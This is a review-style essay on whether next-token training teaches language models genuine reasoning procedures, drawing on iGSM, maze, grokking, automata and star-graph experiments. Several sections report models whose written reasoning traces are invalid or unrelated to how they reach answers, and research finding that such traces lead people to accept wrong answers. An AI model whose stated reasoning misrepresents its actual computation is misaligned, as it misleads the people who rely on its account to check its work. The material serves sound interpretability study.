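
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
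- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The answer follows from the text, even though the biology is unrealistic. iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and 336 becomes 14.

| Quantity | Calculated from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea in each manatee | given | 18 |
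| A, manatees in each salt marsh | 3 + w | 21 |
| Q, salivary glands in each manatee | A | 21 |
| m, organs in each manatee | Q + w = 39 | 16 |
| z, organs in each salt marsh | A × m = 336 | 14 |
| walruses in each estuary | given | 2 (not needed) |

The middle column describes the problem's dependency graph, which maps each quantity to the quantities it depends on. The problem doesn't include a rule for counting organs. The model must have learned to treat ilea and salivary glands as organs, and to multiply the number of organs in a manatee by the number of manatees in a marsh.

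In the training text, each problem comes before its solution. The solution defines one quantity per sentence, as in "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18", and never uses a quantity before defining it. The solution to this problem takes five operations and leaves out the walruses because the answer doesn't depend on them. The main training set has problems with up to 15 operations, and the hardest tests have problems with 23.

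### Evidence of planning

Ye and colleagues trained a network the size of GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, only on iGSM text. They counted a solution as right only if every step was right. The model solved about 99% of new problems of the kinds it had trained on, 92% of problems with 20 operations, and 77% of problems with 23. It can't have done this by storing solution patterns and filling in the numbers, because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion patterns and the researchers kept the test patterns out of the training text.

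The model's solutions were also almost always as short as possible. A model that calculated every quantity it could would have included the walruses. To leave them out, the model had to work out which quantities the question required, and the researchers used probes to look for signs of this. Before the model began its solution, a probe predicted whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. Other probes predicted which quantities the model was ready to calculate next and, even before the question appeared, whether one quantity depended on another. The probes did worse on a network with random parameters.

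Ye and colleagues' probes show that the model has what it needs to choose its first step well. Ye and colleagues also conclude that it has the full list of necessary quantities before it starts writing, but the probes don't quite show that. To test for a quantity, they added its name to the end of the text and read the model's activity after the name. The model may therefore have worked out whether the quantity was necessary only after processing its name.

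The model's mistakes are better evidence that it uses this information. When the researchers changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. On changed problems that originally took 20 operations, the probe classified 95% of all quantities correctly but only 39% of these unnecessary ones. It labeled most of them as necessary, which matches the model's mistake of calculating them. Intervening on the activity would test this more directly, but a probe that had picked up something irrelevant probably wouldn't make the same errors as the model.

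Depth mattered too. In a harder version of iGSM, a 4-layer network solved 27% of problems with 32 operations, while a 20-layer network with about half as many parameters solved 87%. The later layers were better at recognising necessary quantities several links away from the question. We would expect this if the network starts at the question and works backwards through the graph, going further with each layer.

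Ye and colleagues infer that the model has learned to reason, and that it plans much as people do but without writing the plan down. This is close to the argument that prediction teaches latent thoughts. The training solutions run only forwards, from the given numbers to the answer, and none includes a planning step such as "I need the organs in a manatee, so first I need its ilea". But a model that computes which quantities the answer depends on can better predict which one the next sentence will define.

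iGSM text is much more regular than what people write. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a small test in more ordinary conditions, in which iGSM problems replaced 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2, a language model with a billion parameters. The longest of these problems had 10 operations, and the model went on to solve one with 11. That is only one step further, but it suggests that a model can pick up the method even when nearly all its training text is about something else.

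### Right answers from wrong steps

In a reply published in September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues trained models by the same recipe but scored the final answer and the trace separately. Their checker compares every step with the dependency graph. In the manatee problem, for example, it would reject a trace that calculated the organs in a manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. The value would be right, because A and Q are both 21, but the step should use Q because a manatee's organs are its salivary glands and its ilea.

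On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, although every trace in the training text was valid. Slightly over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had the right format and correct arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to see that they were invalid.

The correct answers with invalid traces don't show that the model got its answers some other way. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and in 377 of them a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of those 377, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step still gave the right result, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM because any product that includes a zero is zero. Most of the other invalid traces did not parse, for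 instance because the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a small u.

The counts for all 4,096 problems at this level suggest that the answer usually depends on the trace. The answer was right 94% of the time when the trace was valid and 32% when it was invalid. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. If the model computed its answers separately from the steps it wrote, accuracy shouldn't differ this much between valid and invalid traces. Hard problems could cause errors in both the trace and the answer, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

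The 31.6% also comes from a weaker model than the one Ye and colleagues trained. Their model gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the problems with 23 operations, while the new one did so on 39.7%. Even if the original model also answered every other problem correctly, at most 23.2% of its correct answers could have had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues don't explain the gap between the two models, and training for twice as long hardly reduced it.

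They claim that a correct answer is not good evidence of a valid trace, and that it becomes worse evidence on problems longer than those in training. An invalid trace, they write, does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network. They did not measure whether the traces record the computation that produced the answers.

### Changing the question

Puduppully and colleagues also disputed the evidence for planning. Every question in the training text is about the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, which no other quantity depends on. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs in a salt marsh. A model could therefore write the shortest solution by always solving for the quantity at the end of the graph, without using the question.

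One way to make the model's task harder is to add more irrelevant sentences while still asking about the end of the graph. The model still did well, and only about 1% of its correct solutions included an unnecessary quantity. The other way is to keep the text the same and ask about a different quantity. If the question about the manatees became "How many salivary glands does each manatee have?", the model could stop at Q, while a model that ignored the question would go on to calculate m and z.

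On problems built with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. With the extra irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model calculated were on the way to the end of the graph, compared with about a quarter of those it could have calculated. So the model has a habit of calculating towards the end.

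Puduppully and colleagues describe this as a failure of minimality. But more than 90% of the correct solutions included nothing unnecessary, even when the problems contained many irrelevant sentences and a kind of question absent from training. A model that only worked toward the end of the graph would have failed far more often. The results fit a model that usually works out what the question needs and sometimes falls back on a habit that always worked in training. They also fit the probe results from the first study, where the model's activity marked the unnecessary quantities as necessary.

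In another experiment, the training solutions calculated every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones. Models trained on these solutions did the same, and only 40% of their solutions to problems with 15 operations were as short as possible, compared with 99.9% for the original model. This shows that short solutions come from the training text, not from a general tendency to do only what is necessary. Writing them may still require planning, since a model can imitate short solutions to new problems only if it can tell what to leave out.

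### Scrambled traces and borrowed traces

If models learn from the meaning of the steps, corrupting the steps should stop them learning. Puduppully and colleagues corrupted them in two ways. To scramble a trace, they shuffled together all the tokens in its first few sentences and left the rest unchanged. To swap traces, they gave each problem a different problem's trace, followed by the correct answer to the original problem. The table shows how often models trained on each kind of text answered correctly.

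| Traces in the training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| none, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did no measurable harm, even on problems longer than any in training. None of the resulting traces passed the checker, because each began with a jumble of tokens. But the jumble still contained useful results. In one example, the model took two correct values, 13 and 22, from the jumble and used them in later, readable steps. In another, it took the wrong number, and the mistake carried through to the answer.

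*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between the tokens as something the model uses and the English text people read in them. The scrambled part is useless as English, but the model can still use it to store intermediate results. However, it has to produce those results without the usual order of steps, which is probably manageable for the first few quantities and harder for later ones. This may be why scrambling 30% of the sentences was so much worse.

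Swapped traces are unrelated to the problem. A model trained on swapped traces was asked about the bones of a shark. It wrote about canned peas and chicken wings, gave each a value of zero, and then correctly answered 11. Models trained this way solved 82% of the problems in the training range. That average is high because most of those problems are short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems, it did little better than always answering zero.

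The model that wrote no trace scored 88% in the training range, so the model with swapped traces must have been solving the short problems in its forward passes, without help from those traces. On problems with eleven operations, the scores were 30% with swapped traces, 49% with none and 100% with valid ones, so solving long problems reliably in this task requires steps with the right content.

### Mazes

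An earlier study had found almost the reverse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training text included traces of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* works as follows:

1. Keep a list of open squares, which the search has reached but not yet explored. At first it contains only the start.
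2. Score each open square by f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls.
3. Close the square with the lowest score, and open any free squares next to it that the search has not reached yet.
4. Repeat until the search closes the goal, then follow the steps back to the start.

The trace records each square when the search opens or closes it. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), then at the start g is 0 and h is 1 + 2 = 3, and the search adds "close 1 3 c0 c3" to the trace when it closes that square. A program can replay the trace and find any step that breaks the rules, such as exploring a wall.

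The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on branching mazes, which have no loops, and others on mazes with randomly placed walls. They then tested the networks on both kinds and on two unfamiliar kinds, long-corridor mazes and open caves. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which a network found a legal path to the goal.

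| Training mazes and traces | Branching | Corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| branching, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| branching, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| branching, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they were about as accurate as models trained on correct traces, and much more accurate when the training mazes had random walls. Results were similar with different random starting parameters or a different shuffle of the traces. As the share of swapped traces rose, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

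The correct traces did teach the models a good deal about A*. When a model trained on correct traces solved a maze of the kind it was trained on, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time for branching mazes and 81.1% for mazes with random walls. Validity fell on problems that needed longer traces, as it did in iGSM, whereas a program running A* would follow its rules equally well at any length. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16%, and only 52% of those solutions had valid traces.

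Trace length was also an unreliable guide to a maze's difficulty. A model trained on branching mazes wrote longer traces for those mazes when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) concludes that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. The same model solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space, and it often wrote until it reached its length limit.

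Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding correct paths regardless of the traces. On branching mazes, the accuracy of the model with correct traces rose from 80% to 90% and its traces stayed valid, while the accuracy of the model with swapped traces rose from 83% to 99.5%. On mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model with correct traces rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

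### Why swapped traces failed in maths

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tests in the two studies were hard in different ways. Corridors and caves arrange the walls differently, but the grid stays the same size. A longer iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. A forward pass can do only a limited number of these, so when the problem is long enough, the model has to write down real intermediate results.

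Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in networks trained on made-up facts. One task was to follow a chain, such as from Alice to her employer, then to the city where it is based, then to that city's country. The networks had learned all the separate facts, but the tests used people and places that had never appeared in a training chain. Networks that wrote out the links got every two-link chain right, and networks that gave only the answer got none right. On finding the largest of three values, which a network can do more easily in parallel, networks scored 96% with the steps and 91% without.

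This explains why swapped traces fail on long maths problems, but not why they help in mazes, where they raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. They may help because the extra tokens give the network more room to compute, regardless of their content. But swapped traces also provided extra tokens in iGSM, and there the model did slightly worse than with no trace. The difference may come from the form of the answer. An iGSM answer is a single number, so the model has to finish the whole calculation before writing it. A maze answer is a path, which the model writes one step at a time, so it can do part of the work while it answers. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple first test would be to try the models with swapped traces on mazes that need longer searches, since the length experiment used only correct traces.

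The benefit of swapped traces may also be limited to small models trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, further training on branching mazes with the A* steps written in English. It solved 99% of mazes with corridors after training on correct traces, 77% after swapped traces and 78% after paths alone. For caves, the figures were 53%, 38% and 62%. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their main ones, because swapped traces led to much better scores than no training at all. But swapped traces were no better than paths alone on any kind of maze except random walls, where both scores were below 1%. Correct traces were clearly the best for corridors, so these results are closer to the maths result.

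### Are the written steps thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on the maze study to argue that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking". They argue that people read meaning into these tokens because the traces look like human working, as when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha". They also report that models trained to answer questions did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones, and that showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Kambhampati and Palod worked on this paper, the maze study and the reply about iGSM, so the three are not independent.

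They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it makes no sense to a person. They accept that traces help models and may sometimes be readable as reasoning, but argue that users can't rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer.

That is good advice for users, and the invalid traces in both studies support it. But the experiments may not show how models use traces that make sense. When a model is trained on swapped traces, the steps are irrelevant to the answer in every example, so it would be strange if the model used them. A model trained on valid steps might still use them.

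In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested this by changing the steps that trained models wrote. Their small transformers learned to solve problems such as 2 × 9 − 19 by writing 18 − 19 and then the answer, keeping only the remainder after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96. If an experimenter changes the 18 to 50 after the model has written it, a model that relies on the step will answer 31, while a model that calculates directly from the problem will still answer 96.

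With error-free training text, relying on the step and calculating from the problem have the same loss, because both always lead to the same answer. The models learned to rely on the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since using the step takes one operation and solving the full problem takes two. They then replaced the number in some of the training steps with a random one, a milder form of the corruption caused by swapping every trace. The models kept relying on the step when these errors were rare, but switched to calculating from the problem when the errors exceeded a certain rate.

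These models solved a problem with only one intermediate step, but the result suggests how both readings can be right. A model that learns from mostly reliable steps can come to calculate by writing them, which is sense (c) of learning the reasoning, while a model that learns from unreliable steps can write steps that don't help it reach the answer. The stage of training may also matter. Pengmei and colleagues found that early in training, models often gave correct answers with steps that were missing or contradicted the answer, and that the steps and answers came to agree later. Longer training did not remove the invalid traces in iGSM, though.

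The decisive experiment would be easy to run on iGSM. After a model trained on valid traces writes that a salt marsh has 21 manatees, an experimenter could change the 21 to 20 and see whether the model's answer changes from 14 to the value that follows from 20.

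## When does training produce the procedure and when a shortcut?

What a network learns depends on how reliable the written steps in the training text are, but also on how long the network trains, how many layers it has, and what the text before each token already reveals.

### From memorising to calculating

A network can begin by storing answers and later replace them with a procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

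By then the network was adding on dials, much as GPT-J and Llama seem to. The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30 degrees an hour, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. Combine the angles using trigonometric identities. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The 2 is at exactly 60°, so its score is cos 0° = 1.

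On this dial the 3 still scores 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the dial, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds. On a second dial, for example, each hour could move the hand 150 degrees.

| Possible answer to 8 + 6 | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
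| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five dials. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network learned a procedure in sense (c), one whose intermediate quantities cause the answer.

Once the researchers knew which dials to look for, they could follow them through training, and they found that most of the learning came before the jump in accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to use the dials for the training sums, although the loss on new sums hardly changed. That loss fell suddenly only in the next stage, when the network discarded its memorised answers over 4,600 passes.

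In the invoice example, the pressure to learn a procedure came from the loss it saves, but here stored answers already gave a very low loss on the training sums. The pressure came instead from weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training. The dials get the same sums right with smaller parameters than the stored answers need. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never switched from stored answers to the dials.

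The amount of training data also matters. When Nanda and colleagues included enough of the sums in training, the network learned to solve new sums at the same time as the training sums, with no memorising stage. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that training on a smaller share of the possible examples makes the switch from memorising slower and harder, especially for more complex formulas. We would expect this if stored answers take up more room with every new example and a procedure does not.

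It is unclear how often large language models go through such a switch. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of one in Pythia. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network had only one small task to learn, and that analysing it still took a lot of manual work.

### Clocks and pizzas

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two kinds of solution matter for the loss on this task: stored answers and the trigonometric algorithm. But there may be more than one algorithm for this kind of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to give the remainder when a sum is divided by 59. Some networks had ordinary attention and others had to give every position equal weight, and both kinds learned to get every sum right.

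The networks with ordinary attention seemed to combine angles as described above, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. The others seemed to average the two points instead. On a clock face, the point halfway between 8 and 6 is in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. For every pair of numbers that add up to 2 on the clock, the halfway point is on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to find which line the point is on, like finding a slice of pizza. This "Pizza" algorithm avoids multiplying the two inputs, which is hard without ordinary attention.

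The Pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left in place, a Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Zhong and colleagues also built networks that mixed ordinary and equal attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the algorithm the networks learned changed abruptly from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change happened at a larger share. All the networks trained on the same sums, so the network's design determined which algorithm it learned.

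A later study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that these are two algorithms. The researchers compared 703 trained networks and also examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the first layer of neurons arranged the sums in a filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly treats both as versions of one method, which combines several approximate remainders to determine the answer.

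Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the two numbers affected the Pizza network's outputs much more than the Clock network's, but the two networks probably use variants of one method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in the original study arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail, so many networks remain unexplained.

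Researchers can also mistake a procedure for a jumble. Networks that learned to multiply and keep the remainder seemed to use dials of every speed, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, one can therefore add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1, the same remainder as 8. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they saw just a few clear dials. Some of the heuristics in large models might likewise be parts of a procedure that nobody has recognised, though this result isn't direct evidence that they are.

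### Many steps in a few layers

Suppose a lamp is initially off, and a list records for each second whether someone pressed its switch. To work out whether the lamp ends up on, a person would follow the list press by press. A transformer can count all the presses at once with a single attention layer, then check whether the total is odd.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call this a shortcut because it takes far fewer layers than there are steps. It can still be a procedure as defined at the start, since an odd total always means the lamp is on. They proved that a transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states with a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The general method combines steps in pairs, as with the card shuffles. Many systems, including the lamp, need only a fixed number of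 layers however long the list is. The five-card problem probably isn't one of them, for the reason Merrill and Sabharwal gave.

To test whether training produces such solutions, the researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind, using sequences of 100 steps. On every task, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The networks saw at most a million sequences, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones for the lamp, so they can't have memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and some runs did much worse.

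The solutions were less accurate on sequences unlike those in training. In the lamp task, each training step had a 50% chance of being a press, so a list of 100 steps almost always had between 30 and 70 presses. When Liu and colleagues made presses much more or less common, accuracy fell, and it was lower for totals that had been rare in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. The networks seem to have learned separately which totals are odd, which would not help with a total of 90 if none appeared in training. Following the list step by step would work for any total, because it only requires knowing what one press does.

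A parallel method can be exact in principle while the trained version works only over the range seen in training. The researchers fixed this by having the transformer write down the state after every step and by making it favour recent tokens. It then learned the step-by-step method and made no errors on unusual or longer sequences. An older type of network, which updates a single running state as it reads, did the same without writing down the states.

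Missing steps, which are common when people write out their reasoning, also hurt transformers more than the older networks. In the five-card problem, the fewer intermediate orders the training data showed, the more trouble the transformers had finding a good solution.

### The star-shaped graph

Written steps can also hide the part that needs thought. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple puzzle in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model sees a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Suppose the connections are

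8→66, 7→12, 31→8, 40→5, 7→31, 12→40

and the path has to go from 7 to 66. Working back from the goal, 66 comes after 8, 8 comes after 31, and 31 comes after 7, so the answer is 7, 31, 8, 66.

In training, the model always receives the correct path so far. Once the path reaches 31, the model can find "31→8" in the list and copy the 8 without using the goal. Only the 31 is hard to predict, because two connections lead out of 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model quickly learns to copy and then has only that first choice left to learn from.

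The first choice is hard to learn by itself because it takes several look-ups in a row. A network that has learned only some of them still ends up at the wrong node, so its guesses don't improve and training has no partial success to build on.

They trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 large, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Path lengths include the start and goal nodes.

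| Branches | Nodes in each path | Guessing a branch | Ordinary training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, the model did no better than picking a branch at random. Given a random first node, the model followed that branch to the end almost every time on graphs with up to ten branches, whether or not it led to the goal. Smaller transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, failed in the same way. The researchers trained some of them for up to 500 passes to check for a late jump like the one in modular addition, but saw none.

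One remedy was to replace the earlier nodes with a meaningless token during training, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 large then solved most kinds of graph, and learned the nodes nearest the goal first. But the task was often too hard to learn, and networks without pretraining succeeded only on the simplest graphs. Writing the path from goal to start was more reliable, because each node then has only one possible predecessor.

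In another test, the researchers trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, with no path after it to copy, and it still only guessed. So the first node is hard to learn even without copying, and copying does harm by removing the help that the rest of the path could have given in learning it.

The result weakens one step in the argument that prediction teaches reasoning, the inference from falling loss to learned thinking. The graph fully determines the path, so the path's entropy given the graph is zero. Yet with five branches the model guesses the first node, which gives a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on that node. The network has enough capacity to solve the puzzle, since the same network does so when the text runs backwards.

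However, Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they list several ways a model might avoid the problem. Models can learn short paths, and a model might have learned path-finding from worked examples elsewhere in its training text. They suspect that the same failure affects fiction, where an author may plan a twist before writing the scenes leading up to it, but they have not tested this.

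The iGSM models did learn to look ahead from ordinary next-token prediction, and two differences may explain why. Their problems came in many lengths, so the models could learn from the short ones first. Nearly every sentence of a solution also had to name a quantity needed for the answer, so the training signal to plan did not disappear after the first choice.

### Text in a workable order

Addition poses a similar difficulty, because the first digit of an answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small network on three-digit addition, it learned from fewer examples if it wrote the units digit first. Hiding the earlier digits of the answer also helped, but less.

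Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, kept the usual order of digits and changed the method instead. They used GASING, an Indonesian way of teaching arithmetic that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when necessary. For 347 + 285:

1. Add the hundreds to get 5.
2. Add the tens to get 12. Raise the 5 to 6 and write the 2 after it, which gives 62.
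3. Add the units to get 12. Raise the 2 to 3 and write the 2 after it, which gives 632.

A program wrote out such steps in Indonesian for 90,000 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of up to three digits. The researchers trained a new model with 86 million parameters on this text, using only next-token prediction. It solved over 80% of new problems, although its training text covered less than 5% of all possible problems.

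The model learned how the steps of the procedure fit together before it could reliably do the single-digit calculations within them. Early in training, blocking its access to a step needed for the next calculation already did more damage than blocking an irrelevant one. But it still got many single-digit calculations wrong, and those errors carried through to its answers. Accuracy then rose from under 10% to about 60% as these calculations improved.

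This is good evidence that ordered text can teach a procedure through prediction alone. It is much weaker evidence for the left-to-right method in particular, because Lumbantobing and Situngkir did not train a comparison model on the usual right-to-left method. They also did not test on numbers longer than those in training.

### A place for the carry

Layout can matter even when the text shows no intermediate steps. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer immediately. Three runs with spaces between the digits ("4 7 3 8" instead of "4738") got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers exactly right, while a single run without spaces got 1%.

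Carries in multiplication can be large. In 23 × 45, the units give 15, so the answer ends in 5 and 1 carries over. The tens give 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22, and adding the carry makes 23. In four-digit problems, the carry can reach 30 and the middle digits depend on the most products, so the network learned those digits last.

The network predicts each digit from the space before it. The researchers found rings in its activity at those spaces, with the angle around each ring corresponding to the size of the carry. They then copied the activity at one space from a problem with a carry of 5 into a problem with a carry of 10. Where possible, they chose pairs in which the column's own products had the same total. For the thousands digit, the answer changed as predicted in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. A similar search for a carry in Llama had found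 little.

The swap would work equally well if the space held the column's total with the carry included, so its success doesn't show that the space holds the carry alone. For some other columns, the carry appeared first at a neighbouring space and the swaps worked less well.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because, without them, the network has to use the same position to represent one digit and predict the next. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and the researchers have not yet tested the two explanations separately. Their training data was also full of problems that need many carries, unlike ordinary text. The network reached 100% accuracy when it could write out its working.

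### From small networks to large ones

These experiments used small networks because researchers can control the training data. The table compares each effect with what is known about larger language models.

| Condition | Effect in small networks | How far it carries over to large models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training and more varied examples, with weight decay | Towards a procedure and away from stored answers | Uncertain. Pythia's arithmetic rules built up gradually, with no sign of a switch. |
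| Type of attention and width of the network | Changes which version of a procedure it learns | Partly. GPT-J and Llama also add on dials, but how they combine two dials is unknown. |
| Far fewer layers than steps | Towards a parallel method that can fail on unfamiliar totals and lengths | Partly. Language models trained on card shuffles combine them in groups, but Qwen3 models could rarely track even four rotations without writing. |
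| A written record of every intermediate state | Towards a step-by-step procedure that works on longer inputs | Fairly well. Qwen3-32B tracked rotations far better when it wrote out its reasoning, though it did worse on longer problems. |
| Correct earlier steps that make later tokens easy to copy | Towards copying, with a guess at the hard first choice | Uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested nothing larger than GPT-2 large. |
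| Text in which each token follows easily from the earlier ones | Towards a procedure | Plausible, since a chain of thought lets a model work in a convenient order before it answers. The direct tests used small models. |
| A separate position before each digit of the answer | Towards an internal carry | Unknown. The study used one size of network, and models such as Llama read up to three digits as one token. |

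## Do models that predict people's words and choices reason as people do?

Networks can learn procedures that work but that people don't use, such as adding numbers on dials. Learning the reasoning in sense (d) requires learning the writer's own procedure, not just one that works.

### Signs of a shared method

Since Ana and Ben both write 42, a matching answer is weak evidence of a matching method. Other kinds of likeness are more informative:

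- Shared errors. A model that sometimes gives 32 when asked for the correct sum looks more like Ana than like Ben.
- Shared difficulty. A model that carries should find 17 + 25 harder than 12 + 25, as Ana does.
- Shared effects of wording. People often solve a problem in one setting and fail the same problem in another.
- Matching intermediate steps, which researchers can test in a model by swapping its activity.

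The first kind of evidence needs careful interpretation, because a model predicting what Ana will write can give 32 a probability of 0.1 based only on how often she writes it.

A model can also resemble people without using the same method. It may copy the pattern from human text. The similarity may also come from the problem, since long sums take longer by any step-by-step method, or from training with rewards for correct answers, which can teach a model to write more when a problem is hard.

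Models that predict text better do not necessarily make more human-like guesses. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that large language models now predict the next word much better than people do, so the models' predictions are becoming less like people's.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model on people's choices. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, the participant sees how leafy and branchy a tree is and presses a key to plant or reject it. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these records, computing the loss only on the people's choices, and called the result Centaur.

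The tests of Centaur used participants and experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the loss per choice, converted to bits. The specialised models are psychologists' existing models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
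| Three slot machines (training had two, or more than three) | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
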